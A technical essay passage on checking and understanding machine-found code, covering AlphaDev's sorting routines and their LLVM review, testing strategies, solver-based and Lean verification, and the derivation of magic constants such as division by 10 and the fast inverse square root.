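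The failed test is a little stranger than it looks, since the last two numbers in (3, 1, 2) are already in ascending order. The formulas in Mankowitz and colleagues' table sort this input correctly:

$$\min(3,1)=1,\qquad \max(\min(3,2),1)=2,\qquad \max(3,2)=3$$

Justine's translation needs the opposite order, with the second number larger than the third, because it puts the smaller of the first and third numbers in first place without considering the second. Given (3, 2, 1), it returns (1, 2, 3). The reversal probably comes from the order of the operands in a comparison, which the two main styles of x86 assembly write in opposite ways. A user therefore has to know which order the two values must be in, not just that they must be in order. The comment in the C++ version specifies that the values are "ordered according to the comparator", the comparison function that the caller is sorting by.

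The trick is easier to see in the C++ version. Here is its calculation for ascending order, with simplified names. The notation `r ? p : q` means p if r is true and q otherwise.

```
r1  = z < x
tmp = r1 ? z : x      the smaller of x and z
z   = r1 ? x : z      the larger of x and z
r2  = tmp < y
x   = r2 ? x : y      uses the old x, where tmp might seem natural
y   = r2 ? y : tmp
```

In effect this function inserts x into an ordered pair, y and z. If y and z are in the wrong order, it can destroy data. Given (3, 2, 1), it returns (3, 2, 3).

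The five-element routine in the library uses the function three times. In LLVM's source code it has six steps, which in plain words are:

```
order x1 and x2
order x4 and x5
insert x3 into the pair x4, x5
order x2 and x5
insert x1 into the pair x3, x4
insert x2 into the pair x3, x4
```

The second step sets up the condition that the third requires. The third leaves x3 and x4 in order, which the last two steps need, and the fourth doesn't touch either of them. Anyone rearranging these lines would have to check all of this, but the source has no comments there describing the dependencies. The routine always makes nine comparisons, but the comment above it gives the number as 4 to 10, which is true of an older version with branches.

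Each insertion saves one instruction, so by the earlier formula the routine should take 46 − 3 = 43 instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues based the library version on an AlphaDev program of that length, which they preferred to the 42-instruction program because it led to more efficient C++. The library's four-element routine has five ordinary comparators and no insertions, which is consistent with AlphaDev not finding a program shorter than 28 instructions.

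### The review at LLVM

The C++ versions of these routines are in libc++, the LLVM compiler project's C++ standard library. DeepMind's researchers submitted them in early 2022, more than a year before the paper came out. According to LLVM's description of the patch, the functions "have been generated using Reinforcement Learning" (training by reward), so the reviewers knew that a machine had found the code.

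The first comments on *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* came on 26 January. Klauser (2022) guessed that the new code made the compiler produce conditional moves, asked about poor results for lists of four, and added, "I haven't yet looked at the logic itself very closely." O'Dwyer (2022) wrote seven minutes later, after having "just glanced briefly" at the code. Gelmi (2022), who had submitted the patch, confirmed the guess about conditional moves. Klauser approved the patch on 2 February but noted that there was no way to force the compiler to produce them. On 7 February a third reviewer, Dionne (2022), described the patch as replacing branches with conditional moves for number types and wrote that "that's basically where the improvements come from", without mentioning the swap move. Mankowitz and colleagues later credited the improvement to both the branch-free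 code and the swap move.

Dionne's message also asked for changes, and the review went on for another two months. On 10 February O'Dwyer pointed out that the new functions made needless copies of the caller's comparison function. An existing test should have caught this, so O'Dwyer asked Gelmi to find out why it hadn't and to add a test that would.

The most important question in the review was how the patch would affect sorts with slow comparisons. C++ programmers can sort by any rule they like by supplying a function that compares two items, and that function may be slow. The branch-free routines call it more often on average than the old ones did. On 23 March Dionne was still "trying to make sure I understand all the implications", and restated the trade-off to check it: the patch saves time if branches take longer than comparisons, but loses time if comparisons are very slow. Dionne suggested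 limiting the new code to simple comparisons such as "less than", and asked for more tests of sorting in general.

The researchers limited the patch to a few comparison functions that were known to benefit. On 6 April Dionne called this version "a no-brainer" and accepted it, and Klauser added it to the library two days later. The reviewers had spent most of their effort on how the routines would behave in a library that other people use in unpredictable ways. The argument about L and t doesn't help with that, because it shows that the routine sorts three numbers correctly, not how long a caller's comparison function takes.

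### What has happened to the routines since

In *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, posted in March 2024, outside contributor Ashouri (2024) proposed a different way to write the insertion function. Ashouri's version compares the old x with y and then with z, which shows directly whether x belongs before, between or after them. Its first output is the smaller of x and y, as in the paper's formula. Ashouri reported that it made the compiled three-element routine one instruction shorter. Klauser asked how this was an improvement, since part of the argument for it concerned the order of equal items, which doesn't matter for identical numbers. The later source code keeps AlphaDev's form.

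In August 2024 Klauser simplified the whole sorting function but kept the calculations in the AlphaDev routines the same (Klauser, 2024, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*). Kornienko (2024) then reported that the new version was 5 to 25% slower on small lists, depending on the platform, but 1.3 to 2 times as fast on lists of more than 5,000 items. Dionne suggested withdrawing the change and splitting it up to find the cause of the slowdown. The developers withdrew it, but on 30 October Klauser (2024), in *Reapply "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*, restored it, arguing that it was an improvement overall.

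The same change gave the insertion function a return value, which the three-element routine stores under a name meaning "swapped". With the simplified names used above, the new last line is:

```
return !r1 || !r2
```

This means "true unless r1 and r2 are both true". But the precondition rules that out, because when r1 is true, tmp is z, and r2 could then be true only if z were less than y. The function therefore returns true for every allowed input, including (1, 2, 3), where it moves nothing. Returning `r1 || !r2` would fix this. The mistake doesn't affect the order of the three numbers. It is hard to spot by reading the line on its own, but obvious to anyone who uses the argument that justified the missing copy.

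### What "incomprehensible" could mean

The reason for the missing copy fits into two bullet points, and most programmers could check it in a few minutes. Yet an expert who had reviewed AlphaDev's sorting and hashing code wrote in an online discussion that the search had arrived at something incomprehensible to humans, though it had found no completely new approaches. The expert took this as evidence that the best programs are very inhuman.

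The comment also covered the hashing code, which poses a different difficulty because it uses numbers without showing where they came from. Applied to the sorting code, the comment makes most sense as a remark about reading the assembly listing from top to bottom. A programmer writing a routine usually has a purpose in mind for each register at each moment. In AlphaDev's three-element routine, rcx holds a number that may be out of date, and whether that matters depends on a comparison several lines later. The five-element routine has much more to keep track of. Justine found that the compiled ARM64 version uses 11 registers, and doubted that anyone could hold 11 variables in mind at once.

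The explanation with L and t is much easier to follow. A reader can use it to find a bug without picturing all the registers at once or imagining writing the code that way. It works for the five-element routine because the researchers had already turned the assembly code into six steps with a named function for the insertions. Justine thought such a function was valuable because people understand hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones. A reader with only the assembly listing would have to discover those steps first. The six steps also don't explain the 42-instruction routine, because it saves one more instruction than the three insertions account for.

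## Checking that the code is right for every input

The argument about L and t proves that AlphaDev's three-element routine is correct, but most machine-found code comes without such an argument. A reviewer can still test the code on some or all inputs, use a solver to search for an input that gives a wrong answer, or ask for a proof that a computer can check. These methods go roughly from weakest to strongest, and even the strongest can leave the reviewer without knowing why the code works.

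### Testing some inputs, and testing all of them

A passed test proves that the code is right for one input. If a tester picks n inputs at random and all of them pass, we can be 95% confident that the code fails on fewer than about 3 in every n inputs. At that confidence level, a function of one 32-bit number that passes a million tests could still give nearly 13,000 wrong answers. The version of signum with neg in place of negx gives only one wrong answer, so a million random tests would miss it more than 99.9% of the time. An experienced tester would try the most negative number, because doubling and negating often go wrong there, but that choice depends on knowing something about how the code works.

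Signum has few enough inputs to test them all, which takes about four seconds at a billion tests a second. At 50,000 a second, the rate of Massalin's quick test, it would have taken 24 hours for each program. A complete run shows whether the code is correct, if the expected answers are right. To learn that negx matters in the third line, the tester would also have to change that line and run every test again.

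Testing every input soon becomes impractical as inputs get larger. The four-line minimum routine takes two 32-bit numbers, and trying every pair at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A routine that sorts three 32-bit numbers has $2^{96}$ possible inputs.

### Thirteen inputs in place of $2^{96}$

The three-element routine needs far fewer tests, because it only compares and copies its numbers. Its comparisons give the same results for (3, 1, 2) as for (900, −5, 40), so it makes the same moves for both. One test is enough for each pattern of larger, smaller and equal numbers. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, counts 13 patterns for three numbers: six with all three different, six with two equal and one with all three equal.

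Mankowitz and colleagues ran AlphaDev's candidates on every pattern, including those with ties. Their supplement compares the size of this test set with two smaller ones:

| Numbers to sort | Lists of 0s and 1s | Orderings without ties | Orderings with ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 541 |
| 6 | 64 | 720 | 4,683 |
| 7 | 128 | 5,040 | 47,293 |
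| 8 | 256 | 40,320 | 545,835 |

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in a preprint of *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, did not test programs on inputs containing equal numbers. Their search accepts a program if it sorts every ordering of the numbers 1 to n, and they state that any such program is correct for all inputs. They argue that the particular numbers don't matter because the programs contain no constants, and that equal numbers can go in either order.

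The faulty routine described earlier, in which line 10 acts on "greater" instead of "not less", is a counterexample. It uses only the four kinds of instruction that the preprint allows: copy, compare, move if less and move if greater. It sorts all six orderings of three different numbers, but it turns (2, 1, 1) into (2, 1, 2):

| After line | rcx | rdx | rsi | rax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
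| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Line 9 compares 1 with 1. Line 10 now acts only on "greater" and line 11 only on "less", so neither does anything, and the out-of-date 2 stays in rcx.

This is the only pattern of the 13 that fails. "Greater" and "not less" differ only when t equals L, which can't happen with three different numbers. These are the seven patterns with ties, where a is the first number, L and H are the smaller and larger of the other two, and t is the smaller of a and H:

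| Input | L | H | t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | (1, 1, 2) |
| (1, 2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | (1, 1, 2) |
| (2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 2), wrong |
| (1, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | (1, 2, 2) |
| (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | (1, 2, 2) |
| (2, 2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | (1, 2, 2) |

When t equals L, the faulty routine leaves a in rcx, where L should go. This is harmless if a equals L. Otherwise t, which is always either a or H, must be H. Then L and H are equal and a is larger than both, as in (2, 1, 1).

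The preprint is right that the particular numbers don't matter, but its point about equal numbers doesn't apply to conditional moves. When two numbers are equal, neither "move if less" nor "move if greater" moves anything, and tests without ties never cover this case. The three-element program that Ullrich and Hack print handles ties correctly. But the faulty routine has 11 instructions, not counting loads and stores, the same as their shortest programs. If their search was complete, the 5,602 three-element programs it counted as correct include some version of the faulty one.

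Random testing is unlikely to help. If a tester draws three 32-bit numbers at random, the chance that the last two are equal and the first is larger is about 1 in 8.6 billion. If the tester draws whole numbers from 1 to 10 instead, the chance is about 1 in 22.

### Testing with zeros and ones

For sorting networks, a famous result called the zero-one principle allows an even smaller test set than the orderings with ties. A network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s correctly sorts every list of numbers. djbsort (2026), the documentation of a sorting library, explains why with an example. Suppose a network makes a mistake and puts 27 before 18. Replace every input of 27 or more with 1 and every smaller input with 0. The replacement, f, respects both operations that a comparator performs:

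$$\min(f(x), f(y)) = f(\min(x, y)), \qquad \max(f(x), f(y)) = f(\max(x, y))$$

Every wire therefore carries the 0 or 1 that stands for the number it carried before. The network puts a 1 where the 27 was and a 0 where the 18 was, so it also fails on a list of 0s and 1s.

Programs with conditional moves don't have to follow these equations. The supplement to Mankowitz and colleagues' paper prints a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s but turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into (2, 2, 3, 4). Call the inputs a, b, c and d. By line 12 the program has put the smallest of a, b and d (m) in r8d and the larger of b and d (M) in ecx, and ebx holds c. Three of the next five lines determine the first number of the result:

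```
13  cmpl    ecx,ebx      compare c with M
14  cmovge  r8d,ebx      if c was not less, copy m to ebx
17  movl    ebx,(rsi)    store ebx as the first number
```

If c is less than M, the program gives c as the smallest number without comparing it with m. For (4, 3, 2, 1), c is 2, M is 3 and m is 1, so the program stores 2 and loses the 1. With only 0s and 1s, the mistake has no effect, because c can be less than M only if c is 0, and nothing is smaller than 0. The first number in the output is wrong for 10 of the 24 orderings of four different numbers, so a few random tests would probably reveal the mistake.

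The 26-instruction program passes every test with 0s and 1s but fails on distinct numbers. The changed three-element routine fails on (1, 0, 0), which has the same pattern as (2, 1, 1), even though it sorts any three distinct numbers.

Replacing numbers with 0s and 1s never reverses a comparison, but it can turn "less" or "greater" into a tie. If a conditional move would act differently on the tie, the program may behave differently on the 0s and 1s than on the original numbers, and the proof fails. Mankowitz and colleagues proved that the zero-one principle still holds if, whenever a tie would change what a conditional move does, the value it copies and the value it overwrites both lie between the two numbers compared. When the compared numbers both become 0 or both become 1, so do the values between them, and the result is the same whether or not the move happens. Line 14 breaks this condition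 on (4, 3, 2, 1), where the numbers compared are 2 and 3 but the value to copy is 1.

The researchers wanted to avoid running the program on all kinds of input, which checking the condition directly would require. They proved that a stricter condition, which can be checked with only 0s and 1s, is enough. After every tie, both values in the conditional move must equal the tied numbers. The 26-instruction program fails this on (0, 1, 1, 0), where line 13 compares 1 with 1 and line 14 would copy a 0. Allowing only programs that meet the stricter condition let the researchers search for routines for up to eight numbers with about as much computation as for six.

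The stricter condition also excludes some correct programs, including Justine's version of the three-element routine. On (1, 0, 0), line 9 compares 0 with 0 while rcx holds a 1, which line 10 has to overwrite. The routine does meet the original condition, so eight tests with 0s and 1s are enough for it. To show that line 10 meets that condition, we have to show that a lies between t and L whenever t is less than L. It does, because in that case t is a, and this same step explains why AlphaDev could drop the copy. So we already need part of the reason the code works to know which inputs to test. Even the 13-input test set depends on knowing that the routine only compares and copies.

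djbsort goes further for networks that sort by repeatedly merging two sorted lists. Its verification tools start from the compiled machine code for a given length, rewrite it as "min" and "max" operations and break these up into merges. To check a merge of three numbers with five, they need only four tests:

| List of three | List of five |
|---|---|
| 0 1 2 | 3 4 5 6 7 |
| 0 1 7 | 2 3 4 5 6 |
| 0 6 7 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
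| 5 6 7 | 0 1 2 3 4 |

There are four possible sorted lists of three 0s and 1s, and six of length five, so the zero-one principle would require 24 tests. Each test in the table covers six of these. In the second row, for example, a cut-off of 7 turns the lists into 0 0 1 and 0 0 0 0 0. Lowering the cut-off one number at a time to 2 leaves the shorter list the same and changes the longer list's 0s to 1s one by one.

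Using tests like these, the tools verified four versions of the library's code for every length from 0 to 1,024 in about 71 minutes on a large server. Such test sets are easy to get wrong. According to djbsort, Chung and Ravikumar published a set in 1987 that was one test short, and a correct one appeared in 2007. A programmer's code could have passed every test in the 1987 set and still contained a faulty merge.

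### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. To compare two pieces of code, P and Q, a tool writes the output of each as a formula and gives the solver this question:

$$\text{Is there an input } x \text{ for which } P(x) \neq Q(x)?$$

If the two pieces of code give different outputs for some input, the solver returns such an input, and the programmer can run both pieces on it. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two pieces agree on every input.

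For example, the two versions of signum both return c − 2s, where s is the top bit of x, but they set c differently. With negx, c is 1 if 2x is nonzero or s is 1, whereas with neg, c is 1 only if 2x is nonzero. They therefore disagree only if 2x is 0 and s is 1. Doubling loses only the top bit, so if 2x is 0, the other 31 bits of x must be 0. Since the top bit is 1, x must be $-2^{31}$, the input that all of Massalin's tests missed.

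A solver can also rule out mistakes. The original signum would be wrong for a positive number if c were 0, which requires 2x and s to be 0 while x is nonzero. But if 2x and s are both 0, all 32 bits of x are 0, so no positive number gives a wrong answer. Real solvers reason about formulas for individual bits in much the same way. When the formulas don't determine a bit, solvers try a value and follow the consequences. If they reach a contradiction, they record which choices caused it and go back.

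Solvers are especially good at finding rare failures. djbsort's tools use rules to recognize "min" and "max" in machine code and test each rule on a random input whenever they apply it. A separate script checks the rules with a solver. To show the difference, the documentation gives a false rule that a 128-bit value never equals a certain constant. A random test has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of finding the exception, but the solver quickly prints it.

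Tools like these can also reject correct code. djbsort's first tests on 32-bit ARM processors failed because the compiler had split 64-bit comparisons into 32-bit steps that no rule covered. The code passed after a developer added the missing rules.

### What Alive and Alive2 found in LLVM

The LLVM compiler contains many peephole optimizations, rules that replace a few instructions with something faster. People wrote most of them by hand, and many are about as long as Massalin's programs. In *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, Lopes, Menendez and colleagues introduced Alive, a tool that checks such rules with a solver. They translated 334 of the 1,028 rules in one part of LLVM and found that eight were wrong, including six of the 44 for multiplication, division and remainders. LLVM's developers confirmed and fixed all eight.

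One of the faulty rules concerns −(X ÷ C), where C is a constant:

$$-(X \div C) \;\longrightarrow\; X \div (-C)$$

This is true in ordinary arithmetic, but in 32 bits it fails for X = $-2^{31}$ and C = 1. The left side gives $-2^{31}$, because negating that number leaves it unchanged. The right side divides $-2^{31}$ by −1, and the answer, $2^{31}$, doesn't fit in 32 bits. LLVM treats this division as undefined behavior, so the compiler may assume it never happens, and the program may do anything if it does. Four of the eight faulty rules introduced undefined behavior in this way.

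Alive also caught mistakes before they entered the compiler. In August 2014 a developer proposed a change that made one benchmark 3.8% faster. Lopes and colleagues used Alive to find bugs in the first two versions and to prove that the third, which kept the speedup, was correct.

A later tool, Alive2, checks what the compiler actually did to a piece of code, so nobody has to translate the rules. It checks for refinement, which means that the new code can do only what the old code could have done. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that the tool doesn't require the old and new code to be equivalent, because compilers may change a program's meaning in permitted ways.

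In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran the tool of that name on LLVM's own tests. These tests seldom fail, but they mostly compare the compiler's output with the text a developer expected, which may itself be wrong. Alive2 found 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests meant to fail. The researchers reported 47 new bugs, and 28 had been fixed by publication.

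The same work shows that Alive2 can miss bugs when it reports "no counterexample". Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of rounds. In a test on 36 bugs that other people had reported, it missed seven: one because a loop needed about 65,000 rounds, one because of an infinite loop, and five because of a simplification in how it handles memory. When the researchers compiled the SQLite database program, Alive2 proved about 2,300 of the compiler's 12,200 changes correct and found 38 violations. It couldn't decide the rest, mainly because they used features it didn't support.

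Lopes and colleagues also found six bugs that could make the solver, Z3, give a wrong answer. A proof by solver is therefore only as reliable as the solver and the program that writes the formulas. The specification had problems too. LLVM's manual was vague about how one common instruction treats undefined values, and parts of the compiler relied on several different interpretations. Each part could be correct under its own interpretation while the compiler as a whole produced wrong code. A solver can't determine which interpretation is right, so the researchers had to ask LLVM's developers.

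Other tools look for optimizations that LLVM misses. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Missed Peephole Optimizations* (2025) describes one, Lampo, which uses language models. Given 25 missed optimizations that people had already reported, Lampo found up to 17 on average, while Souper found 15. Lampo also found 26 new ones in seven months, of which LLVM's developers had confirmed 15 and acted on six.

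### Proofs that a computer checks

A solver like Z3 usually just reports that no counterexample exists. In Lean, a proof contains every step, written by hand or generated by a program, and a small checker confirms that each one follows from the rules of logic. A mistake will fail the check whether a person, a solver or a language model found the proof, which is why Ye and colleagues could accept proofs written by agents.

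Such a proof can also cover inputs of any size, as the earlier argument for the loop that finds the largest number does. By contrast, djbsort's tools check each length separately, and Alive2 can check only a limited number of rounds of a loop.

The checker can't determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove. A specification for sorting must require that the output be in ascending order and that it contain the same numbers as the input. Someone who forgot the second requirement could prove that a program which always returns three zeros sorts correctly. The 26-instruction program's output for (4, 3, 2, 1), which is (2, 2, 3, 4), also meets the first requirement.

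People can also misjudge what a correct proof covers. After Mankowitz and colleagues announced a proof that sorting three numbers takes at least 17 instructions, Neri replied with programs of 14 and 15 instructions. The shorter one uses a loop, and the other looks up each number's final position in a table. The proof doesn't rule out either program because its search was limited to copies, comparisons and conditional moves.

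A machine-checked proof doesn't have to explain why the code works, either. Someone could prove the three-element routine correct in Lean by following the argument about L and t, or by having the computer check every possible outcome of the comparisons. Lean would accept both proofs, but only the first would help a programmer see why line 10 has to act on ties.

### Proof without understanding

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that formal proofs would never do for programs what ordinary proofs do for mathematics. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result in their own work, and find mistakes as they do so. They argued that proofs about programs would never go through this process because they are long and dull, and nobody would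 want to read them.

Replying in *Social Processes, Program Verification and All That* (2009), Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan agreed that developing proofs and programs is a social activity, but argued that formal verification is compatible with this and should make it easier for people to work together. Machine checking also weakens the original objection. If a computer has checked every step, people no longer have to read the proof to find gaps in its logic. They still have to read the statement of the theorem, and to understand why it is true, they need a proof they can follow.

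Exhaustive searches produce proofs that nobody can follow in this sense. Ullrich and Hack searched for a program that sorts four numbers in 19 instructions, not counting loads and stores. After two weeks, they had ruled out every such program built from their four kinds of instruction. The standard sorting network takes 20, so 20 is the minimum for those instructions. Their mistake about ties doesn't affect this result, because a program that sorts every list must also sort the lists without ties.

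Part of this minimum is easy to explain. Each comparison of two different numbers has two possible outcomes, so four comparisons can distinguish at most 16 orderings. Four different numbers have 24 orderings, so the program needs at least five comparisons. This doesn't explain why it also needs 15 copies and conditional moves, even though AlphaDev's trick saves a copy with three numbers. The search shows that no such saving is possible with four, but explaining why would require a different proof.

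## Recovering the derivation of a magic constant

Code can be short, correct and easy to trace, and still contain a number that the reader can't explain. Programmers call the number a magic constant if the code depends on its exact value but doesn't show where it came from. One subtraction explains the hexadecimal constant D8F0 in Massalin's converter, but other constants take half a page of algebra. Some have a derivation that gives their approximate size but not their last digits, and for others the only evidence is a set of test results.

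### Division by 10

When a program divides an unsigned 32-bit number n by 10, the compiled code usually contains no division:

```
multiply n by 3435973837, keeping all 64 bits of the result
shift the result right by 35 places
```

Compilers replace division by a constant with multiplication because division is slower. *Division by Invariant Integers using Multiplication* (Granlund and Montgomery, 1994) gives a general method and lists 10 cycles for a multiplication and 46 for a division on Intel's Pentium. According to *Optimization of 32-bit Unsigned Division by Constants on 64-bit Targets* (Mitsunari and Hoshino, 2026), gcc, Clang and the Microsoft and Apple compilers now all use this method.

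Shifting right by 35 places divides by $2^{35}$ and drops the remainder, so the two lines multiply n by $3435973837/2^{35}$. A reader can identify the divisor by turning this fraction upside down, which gives 9.9999999994. The constant is $2^{35}/10$ rounded up to a whole number, and the rounding leaves an excess of 2:

$$10 \times 3435973837 = 34359738370 = 2^{35} + 2$$

We still need to know whether the excess can ever change an answer. If m is the constant and e is the excess, the code computes the whole part of

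$$\frac{n\,m}{2^{35}} = \frac{n}{10} + \frac{e\,n}{10 \cdot 2^{35}}$$

The last term is the error, and it always pushes the result up. The numbers most at risk are those that end in 9, because a tenth of such a number is only 0.1 below the next whole number. The answer is therefore right as long as the error is less than 0.1, which means

$$e\,n < 2^{35}$$

With e = 2, this is true for every n below $2^{34}$. A 32-bit number is always below $2^{32}$, so the code is correct for every input.

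Granlund and Montgomery's theorem covers any divisor d and any word length N. If the code shifts by N + ℓ places, it is correct for every N-bit number as long as

$$2^{N+\ell} \le m\,d \le 2^{N+\ell} + 2^{\ell}$$

For division by 10, N is 32 and ℓ is 3, so the condition allows an excess of up to 8. Lemire, Bartlett and Kaser (2020) point out in *Integer Division by Constants* that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and give one that is both. Mitsunari and Hoshino write the exact condition as $e\,M_d < A$, where A is the power of two and $M_d$ is the largest allowed input that leaves a remainder of d − 1. For division by 10 with a shift of 35, it also allows an excess of up to 8.

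### Predicting the first wrong answer

Suppose a programmer halves the constant, rounds it up to 1717986919, and shifts by 34 places instead of 35. This looks harmless, and the new constant has the advantage of fitting in 31 bits. But the excess is now 6:

$$10 \times 1717986919 = 17179869190 = 2^{34} + 6$$

The theorem allows an excess of at most 4 at this shift. A larger excess doesn't prove that the code is wrong, but the argument about numbers ending in 9 shows which inputs to check. The code fails on such a number n once 6n reaches $2^{34}$, at about n = 2,863,311,530.7. For the next number ending in 9, 2,863,311,539, the code returns 286,331,154, which is one too many. It is right for every smaller input.

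From there on, the code is wrong for every number that ends in 9. It stays right for all the others, because even a number ending in 8 has twice as much room for error and would have to exceed 5.7 billion to fail, which doesn't fit in 32 bits. The code therefore gives wrong answers for 143,165,576 inputs, or about one in 30. A few hundred random tests across the whole range would almost certainly find one, but a tester counting up from zero could check two billion inputs without seeing a failure.

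The constant 1717986919 works for signed division by 10. Granlund and Montgomery use it, with the same total shift, in a routine that never multiplies anything larger than $2^{31} - 1$, or 2,147,483,647, which is below the first failure. The constant is safe only when inputs stay below that failure, so copying it unchanged from signed code into unsigned code would introduce a bug.

Some divisors need a larger constant. For 7, the method gives $(2^{35} + 3)/7 = 4908534053$, which takes 33 bits. Mitsunari and Hoshino checked every divisor below $2^{31}$ except the powers of two and found that about 23% have this problem. Compilers have usually kept only the lower 32 bits, 613,566,757, and made up for the missing bit with an extra subtraction, shift and addition. These extra steps are unnecessary on a 64-bit processor. Mitsunari and Hoshino multiply the constant by $2^{29}$ in advance, so that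 the total shift becomes 64 places and the answer is the upper half of the product. The constant for 7 is then 2,635,249,153,617,166,336. In a test loop that divided by 7, 19 and 107, the new code ran 1.67 times as fast on an Intel Xeon and 1.98 times as fast on an Apple M4. LLVM has adopted the method. Anyone who knows the derivation can get from one constant to the other and see that both give correct answers, even though the two numbers look unrelated.

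### The fast inverse square root

Video games calculate how light falls on surfaces, and to do so they repeatedly need $1/\sqrt{x}$. The game *Quake III Arena* used this method, where `0x` marks a hexadecimal number:

```
i = the bits of x, read as a whole number
i = 0x5F3759DF - (i shifted right by one place)
y = the bits of i, read as a floating-point number
y = y * (1.5 - 0.5 * x * y * y)
```

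The programmer's comment beside the second line was "what the fuck?" In *Fast Inverse Square Root*, Lomont (2003) measured the code as about four times faster than the ordinary calculation and found that its error never exceeded about 0.175%.

The explanation starts with how a processor stores fractional numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction M, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A positive number has the value

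$$x = (1 + M) \cdot 2^{E - 127}$$

If a program reads the same bits as a whole number, it gets $I_x = 2^{23}(E + M)$. This is nearly a logarithm. The exact logarithm of x to base 2 is $E - 127 + \log_2(1 + M)$, and $\log_2(1 + M)$ is never more than 0.087 greater than M. With a small correction σ to spread out the difference,

$$\log_2 x \approx \frac{I_x}{2^{23}} - (127 - \sigma)$$

Taking an inverse square root multiplies the logarithm by −½. Algorithmica's *Fast Inverse Square Root* substitutes the approximation on both sides and solves for the bits of the answer:

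$$I_y \approx \tfrac{3}{2} \cdot 2^{23} (127 - \sigma) - \tfrac{1}{2} I_x$$

The right shift in the code computes $\tfrac{1}{2} I_x$, and the magic constant is the formula's remaining term. With no correction (σ = 0), the constant would be 0x5F400000. The constant in the game corresponds to a σ of about 0.045. Any σ between 0 and 0.087 is plausible, so the formula narrows the constant down to about a million candidates out of four billion.

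For x = 16, the arithmetic is easiest to follow in units of $2^{23}$, in which the constant is 190.43243:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| read the bits of 16, which is $1 \cdot 2^{131-127}$ | 131 |
| subtract half of that from the constant | 190.43243 − 65.5 = 124.93243 |
| read as floating point, with E = 124 and M = 0.93243 | $1.93243 \cdot 2^{-3} = 0.24155$ |
| apply the last line of the code | 0.24958 |

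The correct answer is 0.25. The first guess is 3.4% too low and the final answer 0.17% too low.

The last line is one step of Newton's method, which improves a guess at the solution of an equation by following a tangent. For the equation $1/y^2 - x = 0$, the method replaces y with $\tfrac{1}{2}y(3 - xy^2)$. If the guess has a relative error of δ, meaning that it is $(1 + \delta)$ times the right answer, the new error is

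$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2(3 + \delta)$$

Squaring a small error makes it much smaller, so a rough guess is good enough to start from. The logarithm argument requires x to be positive and not so close to zero that the processor stores it in a different format.

### Better constants, first by search and then by theory

Lomont worked out which constant gives the best first guess, 0x5F37642F, and tested it on every floating-point value. It did give better guesses than the original, but the final answers were worse. Lomont then tried the constants on either side of the original, one by one, and found that 0x5F375A86 was the best after a Newton step. These are the largest errors, in percent:

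| Constant | First guess | After one Newton step | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x5F3759DF, from the game | 3.43756 | 0.175228 | 0.000466 |
| 0x5F37642F, derived | 3.42128 | 0.177585 | 0.000478 |
| 0x5F375A86, found by search | 3.43652 | 0.175124 | 0.000465 |

Lomont left open why the best first guess doesn't lead to the best answer. The reason is that the factor 3 + δ in the error formula is bigger when the guess is too high than when it is too low. Lomont's derived constant gives guesses that are at most 3.42% off in either direction. The Newton step reduces an error of 3.42% to 0.178% if the guess was too high, but to 0.174% if it was too low. A slightly smaller constant lowers every guess, which reduces the first of these errors and increases the second. In *Fast calculation of inverse square root with the use of magic constant* (2016), Moroz, Walczyk and colleagues derived the constant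 that makes the two equal. It is 0x5F375A86, the same constant Lomont had found by search.

The formula also points to a bigger improvement. Its result is never positive, so after a Newton step the answers are either exact or too low. Raising them all slightly would put some of the error on the other side and nearly halve the maximum. The 1.5 and 0.5 in the last line, which had looked like fixed parts of Newton's method, are therefore worth adjusting too. Day (2023), in *Generalising the Fast Reciprocal Square Root Algorithm*, recounts that Pizer tuned all three numbers together in 2008 and cut the largest error to 0.0653%, and that Kadlec reached 0.0650% in 2010 after a long search. Kadlec's version starts from 0x5F1FFFF9 and ends with

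$$y \cdot 0.703952253 \cdot (2.38924456 - x y^2)$$

It is the most accurate of these versions and the hardest to explain from the code alone, because the tuning has removed the 1.5 and 0.5 that might have helped a reader recognize Newton's method.

Day gives a procedure that produces constants for this and other fractional powers, and proves that they are the best possible if the arithmetic is exact. Processors round every result, which can shift the best values slightly, so a programmer still has to test the last digits. Day credits the original algorithm to Greg Walsh and Cleve Moler, who knew the bit trick from an unpublished 1986 paper by William Kahan and K. C. Ng. It is still unclear how Walsh chose 59DF for the last four digits. This makes little practical difference, because many processors now have an instruction for the whole calculation.

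### Three tuned numbers in the Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the part of a training program that calculates how to change a neural network's weights after each batch of examples. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the optimizer Muon in 2024. People designed it rather than finding it whole by search, but it contains three numbers that came from tuning: 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. Muon is becoming the usual choice for leading language models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post about making it faster.

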